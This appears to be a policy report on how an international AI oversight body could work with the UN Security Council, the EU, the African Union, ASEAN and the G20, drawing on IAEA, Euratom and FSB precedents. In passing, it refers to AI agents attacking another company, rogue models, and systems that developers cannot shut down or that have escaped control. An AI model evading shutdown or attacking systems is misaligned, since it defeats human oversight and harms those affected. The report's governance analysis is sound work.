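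The Council can act without a breach. Article 39 of the Charter refers to any "threat to the peace", and in September 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, although no government had caused it. It has no comparable practice for AI, and the Center on International Cooperation describes the meaning of Article 39 in this field as underdeveloped. An AI body could therefore use separate triggers for incidents and for breaches by governments. Its director would notify the Council at once of an incident that met a short list of factual criteria, such as serious damage in more than one country or a system that its developer could not shut down. The board would deal with breaches more slowly.

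The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, could veto any Security Council action against themselves. Donald Trump told the General Assembly the day before the Council's meeting that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China was friendlier to cooperation but would not necessarily accept a finding against one of its own companies. The two governments have preferred to discuss notifying each other directly of serious incidents.

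### Trade secrets and model security

An AI evaluator would hold several kinds of secrets, not all of which need the same protection. Details of a company's training methods are commercially valuable. An account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals repeat the attack. The most sensitive item is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

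If an AI body copied Articles II and IX of the IAEA's agreement with the UN word for word, the Security Council could request any confidential information the body held, including model weights. The simplest protection is for the body not to hold the weights, since it could not then be required to hand them over. It can test models on the developer's premises or through a secure connection and keep only the results. Its own agreement with the UN could also limit Article IX to findings and supporting evidence.

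In December 2002 Iraq gave the Security Council a declaration of some 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members received the full text, and the ten elected members later received a shorter version without the passages that could have helped someone build a weapon. The permanent members all had nuclear weapons already, so they learned little from the full text. The same arrangement for AI would give an American developer's secrets to China and Russia. All Council members should therefore receive the same edited version, while independent experts check the full evidence and confirm that the edits have not changed the conclusions.

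Delangue, by contrast, proposes sharing complete agent records. Other companies could use the records to find weaknesses in their own systems, and outsiders could check whether a developer had played down an incident. A reasonable compromise would be to give the records first to those who need to repair their systems and publish them after the repairs. The Council can decide whether an incident threatens peace without knowing the exact commands the agent used.

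### Reporting when a veto is likely

The Syrian case gives real force to the objection that reports to the Council are pointless if the countries most likely to be reported can veto the response. The joint investigation blamed the Syrian government, Russia protected it, and a chlorine attack on the town of Douma followed in April 2018. The OPCW later attributed that attack to the Syrian air force.

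Even so, other governments could act on the findings without the Council. In January 2017 the United States put 18 Syrian officials under sanctions, citing the joint investigation as the reason. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, relying on the work of the investigators they had appointed after the veto. The attacks did not stop at once, but governments that wanted to punish them no longer had to rely only on their own intelligence, which others could dismiss as biased.

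Vetoes have also become more public. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has been required to meet within ten working days of any veto in the Council. If a government vetoed action on an AI incident, the other members could question its reasons at that meeting. They could not override the veto, but they could ask the AI body's director to brief them.

Governments could respond to an AI report with measures that did not work against Syria's air force. They could stop public agencies from buying the model, require power grid operators to remove it or forbid its sale in their markets. These measures would matter to a company that earns much of its income abroad, but they would do little about a system that the developer uses only internally or one that has already escaped control.

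The AI body must make sure that its warning does not depend on the Council's response. Its agreement with the UN should entitle the director to send a factual summary to all UN members at the same time as the confidential report goes to the Council. The clause on written statements in Article VII of the UN–IAEA agreement is a good starting point, but the AI version should name the General Assembly as a recipient and set a deadline of a day or two for ongoing incidents.

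## Regional organisations as members, observers and partners

A government that receives a warning about a dangerous AI model can stop its own agencies from buying it. In the European Union, the power to take a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) off the market lies with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The African Union and ASEAN have no such power, so their headquarters staff could only pass a warning on to member governments. An AI body therefore needs a different link with each of the three.

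### A law, a strategy and a voluntary guide

| | EU | African Union | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 | 55 | 11 |
| Main AI instrument | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Continental AI Strategy, July 2024 | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, February 2024, extended to generative AI in 2025 |
| Force | Binds companies and governments | Guides national policy | Voluntary |
| Responsible office | AI Office, in the Commission's digital department | African Union Commission, department of infrastructure and energy | Meeting of digital ministers, with support from the ASEAN Secretariat |

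The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies to companies directly, without national legislation. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI.

The African Union's strategy asks governments to write national AI strategies, train people and build computing capacity between 2025 and 2030. The African Union Commission can encourage governments to act but cannot penalise those that do nothing. The African Union also makes treaties, but slowly. Its convention on cyber security and personal data needed only 15 ratifications, which took from 2014 to 2023 to collect. A strategy was probably the only instrument that could cover the continent within a few years.

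ASEAN decides by consensus. Its AI guide recommends practices such as risk assessment and human oversight to companies and governments. Individual members can go further, as Vietnam did when its parliament passed an AI law in December 2025. ASEAN's leaders endorsed a regional network for AI safety in October 2025, but the network has no authority over developers.

### How the EU votes in the FAO

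Most international organisations admit only states. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) changed its constitution in November 1991 to admit the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. It did so because the Community's members had handed it much of their power over farming and fisheries and could not make agreements on those subjects in their own right.

Under the FAO's constitution, a regional organisation can become a member only if it consists of sovereign states, most of which already belong to the FAO, and those states have given it the power to make decisions that bind them. When it applies, it submits a declaration of competence, which lists the subjects on which it can decide for its members. The states keep authority over any subject not on the list. Before each FAO meeting, the EU and its member states say which of them is competent on each agenda item and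 which will vote.

If the EU votes in the FAO's conference, it casts as many votes as it has member states entitled to vote, and those states cast none. If the states vote, the EU casts none. Suppose the conference votes on a fisheries agreement that needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and 140 countries outside the EU split 85 to 55.

| Who votes for Europe | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
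|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 85 | 55 | 60.7% | Fails |
| The EU, with 27 votes in favour | 112 | 55 | 67.1% | Passes |
| The 27 governments, split 20 to 7 | 105 | 62 | 62.9% | Fails |

The EU decides on the conservation of fish at sea, so the Commission would cast the 27 votes and the agreement would pass. If the agreement mainly concerned a subject that the member states still controlled, the governments would vote separately and it could fail. Who votes can therefore decide the outcome, and the EU's institutions have gone to court over it. In November 1993, EU fisheries ministers gave the member states the right to vote on an FAO agreement about fishing vessels on the high seas. The Commission sued, and in 1996, more than two years after the FAO had adopted the agreement, the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision because the core of the agreement lay within the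 Community's exclusive powers.

The EU is a member of the FAO, but it cannot vote on the budget or stand for election to the governing council, and it pays a sum towards administrative costs instead of a normal contribution. In the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO runs with the WHO to set food standards, the EU can cast votes only for member states that are present when the vote takes place. The Commission added this restriction when the European Community joined in 2003.

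An AI body should copy the Codex version of the rule, which stops an EU official from casting all 27 member states' votes when some of them are absent. It would also need a rule for the many subjects that fall partly under EU authority and partly under national authority. The AI Act does not cover military uses or national security, for example, but a single incident report could describe a commercial model, a hospital and an intelligence agency. The EU could vote on the model and the governments on the rest only if the body split the item in two.

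Hardly any regional organisation except the EU meets the FAO's conditions for membership. The African Union and ASEAN would not qualify because they cannot make AI rules that bind their members.

### Speaking rights at the United Nations

The European Community became an observer in the General Assembly in 1974. Later treaties gave the EU a permanent president and a foreign policy chief to speak for it, but as an observer it could speak only after the member states. A first attempt to improve its position failed in September 2010, when the Assembly voted 76 to 71 to postpone the question at the request of Caribbean states. Many smaller countries feared that the EU would gain a privileged place next to sovereign states. In May 2011 the Assembly adopted a revised text, resolution 65/276, by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions.

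Since then, EU representatives have been able to speak among the representatives of major groups, take part in the yearly general debate, reply to criticism and have their documents circulated directly. They can also present proposals and amendments that the EU's members have agreed on, but the Assembly votes on these only if a state requests it. The EU still has no vote and cannot co-sponsor a resolution or put forward candidates.

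The African Union has ordinary observer status, which the United Nations' *Intergovernmental organizations designated by the Economic and Social Council* traces to resolution 2011 (XX), adopted for its predecessor in 1965. ASEAN became an observer in 2006. The resolution adopted in 2011 lets the Assembly grant similar rights to any other regional organisation whose members have agreed to let it speak for them. Both the African Union and ASEAN could apply, though ASEAN usually speaks at the UN through the country that chairs it. UN Geneva's *Intergovernmental organizations having received a standing invitation to participate as observers*, which lists observers with a permanent office there, includes the EU and the African Union but not ASEAN. An AI body in Geneva would therefore have to raise ASEAN matters with the embassies of ASEAN's members.

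The EU already speaks for its members on AI. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, represented the EU and its member states at the AI meetings in Geneva in July 2026, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. His department includes the AI Office, so an international AI body would deal with the same director-general on both diplomacy and regulation.

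### China's reported invitation to the Commission

On 23 October 2026 the Cypriot newspaper Philenews, the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az and the Russian agency Interfax reported that China had invited the Commission to join WAICO. All three attributed the story to one source, Rapporteur, a Brussels news site formerly called Euractiv, which relied on unnamed diplomats. According to Philenews, the Commission had told national experts the previous Tuesday that Beijing had offered the EU a place. The Commission would not confirm the offer to Rapporteur or say whether it had replied.

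Later that day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it had received no official invitation, Interfax reported. Both accounts can be true, because a Chinese diplomat could have raised the idea in conversation without sending a letter. Rapporteur reported that 28 countries had joined China, a figure from the signing ceremony in July. By August WAICO had 38 signatories, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The outdated figure suggests that Rapporteur had not checked every detail, though it does not discredit the diplomats. An informal approach seems likely, but there is no public evidence of a formal one.

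Even a formal invitation would face a legal obstacle, because WAICO's membership clause refers only to states. Other treaties avoid this problem by naming organisations such as the EU. The WHO's tobacco convention, for example, lets a "regional economic integration organization" become a party. According to WHO FCTC's *Observers to the Conference of the Parties*, such an organisation may attend the conference as an observer even if it has not joined the convention, while other intergovernmental organisations must apply. The EU could also sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 because the text named it. According to Magliveras's 2026 analysis, no signatory had yet ratified that convention.

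The FAO's formula would not help either, because it requires most of a regional organisation's members to belong already, and no EU country has signed the WAICO agreement. At least 14 would have to join before the EU could, and the EU would then have 14 votes. Magliveras reports that WAICO will base contributions on each member's class in the Universal Postal Union. The EU does not belong to that union, so WAICO would also need another way to set the EU's contribution.

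The Commission could accept only if the EU's governments authorised negotiations and approved the result. The European Parliament would also have to consent to any agreement that set up joint institutions.

Observer status would be much easier. WAICO's Council may grant it to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). An observer seat would let EU officials follow the Council's work on evaluation and standards without taking responsibility for its decisions.

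Politics may rule out even observer status. The Commission signed the American initiative Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU in the summer of 2026. Philenews cites a Reuters report from August that Washington planned to warn participants, particularly those in the initiative's AI opportunities section, that they could not also belong to WAICO. A Commission that had just joined the American initiative would be reluctant to test whether the warning also covered observers. Regnier said that the EU already worked with like-minded partners in the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD.

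Technical contact continues without formal arrangements. CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European standards bodies, reported that the chair of their AI committee, Sebastian Hallensleben, gave a keynote at a standards forum in Shanghai shortly after the WAICO signing, possibly the next day. Such contact can reveal where European and Chinese standards differ, but Hallensleben could not commit the EU to anything.

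The states-only clause matters less for the African Union and ASEAN because some of their member states have already signed. SESEC's list of 37 signatories includes thirteen African states and seven ASEAN members. If all 38 current signatories ratified and voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, so the thirteen African states could block it by voting together. The African Union could coordinate their votes without having a seat itself. The seven ASEAN states would need six more states to vote with them to block a proposal.

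### Euratom and the IAEA

Regional organisations can also do part of an international body's work. The European Commission has inspected civil nuclear material in Europe under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, and it deals with companies directly. In 1990 it placed a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months after the company sent enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it. The IAEA, whose agreements are with governments, has no comparable power over a company.

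When the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires IAEA safeguards, they did not want IAEA inspectors to repeat Euratom's work. They proposed that the IAEA should only check that Euratom's system was sound. Other governments objected that a group of allies would then be certifying itself. Under the agreement signed in 1973, Euratom keeps the accounts and carries out inspections, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings. The IAEA considers how well Euratom's system works, but makes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions.

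The arrangement worked badly at first. The agreement took four years to enter into force, and inspectors from the two organisations then spent years duplicating much of each other's work at the same plants. In 1992 the organisations agreed to share equipment and divide tasks, which reduced the burden on plant operators while preserving the IAEA's right to reach its own conclusions.

In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate and never delivered it. The cargo probably went to Israel. Euratom investigated but did not recover it, and the public learned of the loss only in 1977. Like any other office, a regional inspectorate may be embarrassed to disclose its own mistakes, so an agreement with one should require it to report missing evidence and failed checks as well as completed inspections.

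### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil ran secret enrichment programmes under military governments and suspected each other of wanting nuclear weapons. In 1991 they created ABACC, a joint agency based in Rio de Janeiro. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and vice versa. Each side has the expertise to spot suspicious answers and a strong reason to look for them. A four-party agreement, in force since 1994, lets the IAEA use ABACC's work but requires it to verify the findings independently, as it does in Europe.

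The arrangement came under strain over a new enrichment plant at Resende. In 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels, saying that it had to protect a valuable design, and IAEA inspectors asked for more access. A compromise late that year let inspectors examine more of the surrounding pipes and equipment but not the centrifuges themselves. ABACC could not settle the matter for the IAEA because its two member states, though they monitored each other closely, shared an interest in protecting their technology from outsiders.

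Mutual inspection would be worth considering for two countries whose AI companies compete, since each would have experts who understood the other's systems. Both governments would probably object to revealing model weights, as Brazil objected to showing its centrifuges. Inspectors could measure how a model behaves and how much computing power it uses without copying it.

### The WHO's arm in the Americas

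The Pan American Sanitary Bureau opened in 1902, 46 years before the WHO. The WHO's constitution provided for the Bureau's integration "in due course". Under the agreement the two signed in May 1949, the Bureau became the WHO's regional office for the Americas once 14 American countries had joined the WHO. The Bureau's conference became the regional committee, and its director became the regional director. Both organisations kept their names, though the American one has since become the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO).

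The WHO relies heavily on this office and has few means of checking it. The WHO agreement requires the regional director to give the Director-General "full information" about the Bureau's operations as the regional office. This duty does not extend to PAHO's own programmes, which need only be compatible with WHO policy and separately financed. The regional director drafts the regional budget and submits it to the Director-General. The agreement promises the region an "adequate proportion" of the WHO's budget but sets no figure, and it has no exit clause. The full integration foreseen in the WHO constitution has still not happened.

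A dispute over Cuban doctors exposed the weakness of this division. From 2013 to 2018 PAHO helped Brazil employ thousands of them and passed Brazil's payments on to Cuba. Some of the doctors sued PAHO in the United States, alleging forced labour. PAHO claimed immunity, but in 2022 an appeals court in Washington allowed part of the case to proceed. The programme was PAHO's own, so the information clause gave the WHO no clear right to its records.

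Separate membership of a regional organisation might also let an AI body keep some contact with a state that had left it. When Argentina announced in 2025 that it was leaving the WHO, its government said it would remain in PAHO, so epidemiologists in Buenos Aires and Washington could keep exchanging data.

In an AI agreement, the information clause should cover all the regional partner's work with AI developers, including projects it funds itself. Otherwise a regional office could test a company's model for the AI body while advising the same company for a fee, and report only the testing.

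### Regional reviews of money laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and has about forty members. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries, so the system reaches more than 200 jurisdictions. In a regional body's review, a team of officials from several countries, supported by the regional secretariat, reads a country's laws, visits its banks and police, and writes a report, which the body's members discuss and adopt. The Task Force and other reviewers can challenge a draft that seems too lenient, and the Task Force itself decides which countries to put on its public lists of weak performers.

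Officials who evaluate a neighbour know that its officials may evaluate them next, so they have a reason to be lenient. The central review of drafts counters this, but reviewers can correct only what the visiting team has written down. If the team never asked to see a suspicious bank's files, its report will not show the omission.

The separate memberships cause another problem, because a country suspended from one body can keep its vote in another. The Task Force suspended Russia in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine, but Russia remained a full member of the Eurasian Group, the regional body for much of Central Asia, and kept its vote on its neighbours' evaluations. An AI body that worked through regional reviewers should decide in advance whether a suspended member can still review others on the AI body's behalf.

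### What the EU's AI Office could supply

Among today's AI bodies, the EU's AI Office is the closest to Euratom. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and ask for access to a model through its interface or even its source code. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also report serious incidents to it. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, a developer must send a first report within two to fifteen days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. These reports would be very useful to an AI body without powers over companies.

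EU law does not clearly allow the AI Office to share confidential information with an international AI body. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange such information with regulators in non-EU countries if an arrangement guarantees confidentiality, but it does not mention international organisations. An AI body would probably need an agreement with the EU that treated it like a foreign regulator, or would have to rely on summaries from which officials had removed trade secrets.

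The AI body would also need a way to send information to the AI Office. The Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation, but an outside body has no such right. The AI body could send its findings to the panel, though the scientists might not act on them. An agreement that required the Office to answer within a fixed time would be much better.

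The Office's evidence would have gaps. Its authority depends on a link to the EU market, so it probably does not cover models that American or Chinese companies use only in their own laboratories. Much of its information comes from developers' own tests. The Commission also funds European AI and wants it to succeed, which might make it less strict with a promising European company than with an American one. There is no evidence that it has been, but other governments will wonder about its impartiality, as they did about Euratom's.

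The IAEA's rule for Euratom is the right starting point. The AI body could accept the EU AI Office's documents and incident reports as evidence and repeat a sample of its tests, chosen without telling the Office in advance. It would draw its own conclusions and say publicly which tests it had repeated. Repeating all of the Office's work would be wasteful and would annoy the companies whose cooperation the body needs.

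### Regions without a regulator

An AI body could not rely on the African Union or ASEAN for evaluations, since neither can make a company hand over a model. Most of their members are mainly concerned with systems that others built, tested mostly in English and sold to a local bank or ministry. Safety measures often work less well in languages with little training data, so a test in London may miss failures that appear in Amharic or Khmer.

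These regions would need test results in a usable form and people who could add local tests. An AI body could send summaries of its evaluations to a named office in each government, translate the test questions, and lend staff to a regional testing centre. In Southeast Asia, Singapore's AI safety institute already has much of the expertise. Kenya belongs to the same international network of institutes, but it could hardly serve all 55 African Union member states alone.

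The African Union has built technical capacity of this kind in health. It opened the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The agency now declares continental emergencies itself, and declared one for mpox on 13 August 2024, one day before the WHO declared a global emergency. It cannot order a government to close a market or vaccinate anyone. It works because governments send it data and take its experts seriously. An African AI centre could achieve the same cooperation without a continental AI law.

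ASEAN would find regional reviews harder. Its members avoid criticising each other, and a review that needed consensus would probably contain little about a government that had hidden an incident. The AI body should publish the reviews under its own name, using evaluators from several regions, and let ASEAN discuss them afterwards.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced that China would develop AI application centres with ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and three other groups (WAM, *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance*, 2026). The centres could bring useful equipment and training to countries with little of either. But if they also became the only places in a region able to test AI systems, governments would depend on the supplier's experts to judge its products. An AI body that wanted its own evaluators in those regions would have to pay for them, and the PAHO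 agreement shows why a liaison agreement should state the amount.

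## How an international body works with the G20

The EU and the African Union are members of the G20, but the G20 cannot sign agreements. Organisations that want to work with it rely on invitations and on wording in its published texts. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that drafts rules for banks and markets, has used both more thoroughly than any other body. Its methods are the best available model for an AI body.

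### Two tracks and one declaration

The G20 prepares its summits in two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors run the finance track, which also looks at AI in banks and markets. The sherpa track covers most other subjects, including general AI policy. Sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, negotiate the declaration that the leaders issue at the summit.

The United States opened both tracks for its presidency in December 2025, a year before its summit (The Guardian Nigeria, *S’Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*, 2025). By the end of June the sherpas had reached their second drafting session. Two delegates said that the United States wanted to remove language on poverty, energy transition and gender (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). An AI body that wants a sentence in the declaration should therefore approach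 the sherpas by early summer. It also needs a member to propose the sentence, because guests have no say over the final text.

Cooperation usually develops in this order:

1. The presidency invites the body to a working group or a ministers' meeting.
2. Ministers or leaders publish a text asking the body for a report or a proposal by a certain date.
3. The body reports back, normally to ministers first.
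4. The leaders endorse the result.
5. The body monitors what governments do about it and reports again.

None of these steps creates a legal duty, but a published request with a deadline gives the body something to cite if the next presidency loses interest.

### A banking rule from request to review

During the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued large banks with public money because their collapse would have disrupted payments and lending. The G20 wanted investors to bear the losses next time. At St Petersburg in September 2013, its leaders asked the FSB to assess whether the largest banks had enough loss-absorbing capacity and make proposals by the end of 2014. This capacity consists of shares and long-term debt that the authorities can write off, or convert into new shares, to keep a failing bank running.

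| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5–6 September 2013 | Leaders make the request in St Petersburg |
| 10 November 2014 | The FSB publishes a draft before the Brisbane summit and takes comments until 2 February 2015 |
| 9 November 2015 | The FSB publishes the standard, which leaders approve in Antalya the following week |
| 1 January 2019 | The first minimum applies: 16 per cent of risk-weighted assets |
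| 2 July 2019 | The FSB publishes a review and finds no need to change the standard |
| 1 January 2022 | The minimum rises to 18 per cent |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, counted in proportion to their risk. Since 2022, a bank with one trillion dollars of them has needed at least 180 billion dollars of loss-absorbing capacity. China's largest banks, which relied heavily on deposits and had issued little loss-absorbing debt, had until 2025 to meet the first of the two minimums and until 2028 to meet the second.

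The G20 made the request under Russia's presidency in 2013, and the FSB's staff continued the work through Australia's presidency in 2014 and Turkey's in 2015. The standard took 26 months, which would be too slow for judging a particular AI model but might be acceptable for agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident.

National authorities then had to write the standard into their own rules. The US Federal Reserve did so in December 2016 and the EU in 2019. Even a rule that governments have adopted may go unused in a crisis. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, it held more than the required capacity, but the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS with state support and did not use most of the debt designed for such a failure. The FSB could only study the case afterwards. An AI body that wrote a standard for shutting down a dangerous model would be in the same position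 if a government did not apply it.

### The Board's charter and legal form

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which finance officials from the G7 created in February 1999, according to Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016). The G20's leaders turned the Forum into the Board in London in April 2009 and endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh that September.

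The new Financial Stability Board (FSB) had no legal personality. Mondo Visione reports that G20 leaders agreed at Los Cabos in June 2012 to give it one and wanted the change completed by their next summit, in September 2013. The members met in Zürich on 28 January 2013 and founded an association under Swiss law (FSB, 2013), a legal form also used by FIFA and many Swiss clubs. No parliament had to ratify the change. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, hosts the FSB in Basel under a separate agreement.

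Legal personality did not make the FSB's policies binding. Under Article 10 of its articles of association, its policy decisions create no legal rights or obligations, and members can recuse themselves from work that conflicts with their own laws or policies. The charter relies on publicity instead. Members commit to apply international standards and accept peer reviews, and the FSB reports periodically on how well they have kept those commitments. The bodies that set detailed banking, insurance and securities standards also report to the FSB but keep their independence.

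All the G20's countries belong to the Financial Stability Board, as do Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, which have large financial centres. The EU's institutions, the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and the main standard-setting bodies are also members. Under the original charter, a country's number of seats in the plenary, the main decision-making body, reflects the size of its economy and financial markets.

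Non-members take part through six regional consultative groups, which bring their financial authorities together with members from the same region. The FSB's 2012 report to the G20 recommended writing these groups into the charter so that non-members could comment on policy while it was being developed. New Rules for Global Finance, a coalition of campaigners and academics, considered this insufficient. Its *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013) recommended that the FSB be required to respond to the groups' recommendations, and that the groups' non-member co-chairs become full members of the plenary.

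### What an AI body could copy

If governments wanted an AI body to start work within months, they could set it up as a Swiss association. It could then hire staff and sign contracts with developers in its own name. But registration alone would not give it immunity from the courts, so it would need a separate agreement with Switzerland before it held companies' secrets.

The membership formula would also be useful, because some places that are very important to AI have no G20 seat of their own. The Netherlands is home to the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Singapore has one of the more experienced AI testing institutes. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but it would be much harder to admit because China would object, even though the FSB was able to seat Hong Kong by referring to "jurisdictions" instead of "states".

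In an AI body, a government could use the recusal clause to withdraw from an inquiry into one of its own companies and withhold the evidence. An AI charter could still let a government abstain from the conclusions, but it should require that government to answer factual questions. It should also require the body to reply in writing to each recommendation from the regional groups, which would take little work and address the main complaint about the FSB's version.

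### The G20's record on AI

The G20 began discussing the digital economy under China's presidency in 2016. Germany held the first meeting of digital ministers the next year, and Argentina created a collection of members' digital policies in 2018, according to a ministerial statement kept by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto.

AI became a separate topic for the G20 in 2019, under Japan's presidency. The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI on 22 May, and the G20's trade and digital ministers, meeting in Tsukuba, annexed principles drawn from it to their statement on 9 June. Under the principles, AI should be fair, transparent, secure and accountable. According to AGORA's *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the statement also encourages investment in research and international cooperation. The leaders welcomed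 the principles in Osaka at the end of June. In less than six weeks, a text by mostly wealthy countries had gained the support of China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, none of them OECD members.

The 2019 principles came without a body to monitor them. The Saudi and Italian presidencies collected examples of national policies in 2020 and 2021. India's presidency in 2023 favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, Brazil's in 2024 linked AI to inequality and development, and South Africa's in 2025 ran a task force on AI and data governance. None of these presidencies asked an organisation to check which members had applied the principles.

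### The African Union's seat

The African Union became a full member of the G20 at the New Delhi summit in September 2023. Until then South Africa had been the only African member. Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, the finance ministers endorsed a framework for Africa on debt, development banks, the cost of capital and cross-border infrastructure. The United States dropped most of that agenda in 2026, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026).

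Because the United States did not invite South Africa in 2026, the African Union was the only African G20 member invited to the Miami summit. The African Union's sherpa, Francisca Tatchouop Belobe, met her American counterpart in October to discuss the first draft of the leaders' declaration. Mereja also cites researchers at the Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute, who criticised the African Union for not making its priorities and negotiating aims public.

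An AI body that has an agreement with the African Union could ask the union's sherpa to propose a sentence for the G20 leaders' declaration, perhaps on incident reporting or on testing AI in African languages. The sherpa would need the request early and in a form that the union's members had already accepted, because the AI body cannot expect the sherpa's small team to settle a common position for 55 governments in the weeks before a summit.

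### What the United States kept and dropped in 2026

In *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025), US secretary of state Marco Rubio announced four working groups and three themes: less regulation, secure energy supplies, and new technologies. He also invited Poland to take part throughout the year. The White House has since renamed the technology theme "SI", for super intelligence.

| | South Africa, 2025 | United States, 2026 |
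|---|---|---|
| Ministerial meetings | 25 | 5 |
| Main subjects | Debt, development, climate, inequality | Deregulation, energy, new technologies |
| Summit delegations | 42 countries | 32 countries, the EU and the African Union, as listed in November |
| Heads of international organisations at the summit | Several invited | None invited |

AI became more prominent in the G20 while most other subjects became less so. On 2 September 2026, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on a joint statement and on the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these principles, which never mention AI by name, governments should apply existing sector rules where appropriate, limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot handle, and weigh the drawbacks of delaying a technology.

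The G20 principles are milder than much of the coverage suggests. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cited a White House official who said before the meeting that Washington would press members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that the principles called on members to avoid new regulatory bodies, but the published text contains no such clause. Other governments may have negotiated it away, or Washington may have made the point only in speeches. Ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, while allowing for international discussions and voluntary cooperation. An AI body could work with members on those terms, but it could not claim a mandate from the principles.

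The ministers' joint statement only "acknowledged" the 2019 AI principles. Neither text mentions AI incidents, dangerous capabilities or loss of human control, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two months earlier. Among those present, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen told Business Standard that governments should prepare together for attacks by rogue models. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also spoke there of the need for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

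The finance track was more open to warnings. At about the same time, the FSB's chair told the G20's finance ministers that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to financial stability, Stan reported. An AI body without its own invitation could therefore brief the FSB, which is a legal person and can receive confidential information under an agreement. The FSB would pass on only what concerned banks and markets, so a warning about biological weapons would need another route.

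G20 leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They may struggle to agree on a full declaration. Mereja reports that the foreign ministers failed to produce a joint text in Atlanta on 30 October because of divisions over Ukraine, Iran and South Africa's exclusion, and that Rubio issued a chair's statement instead.

### Speed and exclusion

The G20 can move fast when its largest members want the same thing. It took less than six months to turn the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with a charter, whereas the UN took about seventeen months to set up its AI panel. In September 2026, the United States convened a wider "G20+" meeting on Ebola in New York, where donors offered 2.9 billion dollars in cash and other aid, according to the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. The countries with the leading AI developers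 are all in the G20, and some of their governments could act on a warning the same day.

Ninety-seven of the UN's 193 members have no seat in the G20, either directly or through the EU or the African Union. They may refuse to follow standards they had no part in writing, as happened with tax. The OECD and the G20 wrote rules against corporate tax avoidance between 2013 and 2015, and other governments could join only afterwards. In November 2023, African states asked the UN to negotiate its own tax convention, and a UN committee approved their proposal by 125 votes to 48.

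Membership is not secure either, since the United States could keep South Africa, a permanent member, out of the G20 for a year by not inviting it. The Russian sherpa, Denis Agafonov, called the exclusion illegal because any change to the G20's composition requires consensus, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *G20 : la Russie juge illégale l'exclusion de l'Afrique du Sud* (2026). Poland's foreign minister accepted the same rule when he said that a permanent seat for his country would need the consent of every member, including Russia (Fakti's *Sikorski thanks US for G20 invitation* (2026)). South Africa's presidential spokesman said the country would take a "commercial break" until Britain's presidency, as Vanguard's *South Africa will 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025) reported.

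The exclusion also weakened the troika of previous, current and next presidencies, one of the G20's few means of continuity. Sidiropoulos (2025) warns in *The U.S. G20 Presidency* that the exclusion sets a precedent for later hosts. She also reports that the "G20@20" review, conducted under South Africa's presidency, found that members often fail to carry out their commitments when there is no immediate crisis. This is a serious weakness for AI safety, because most of the useful work, such as agreeing on tests and contact points, has to be done before a crisis.

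### Outreach groups, longer mandates and two audiences

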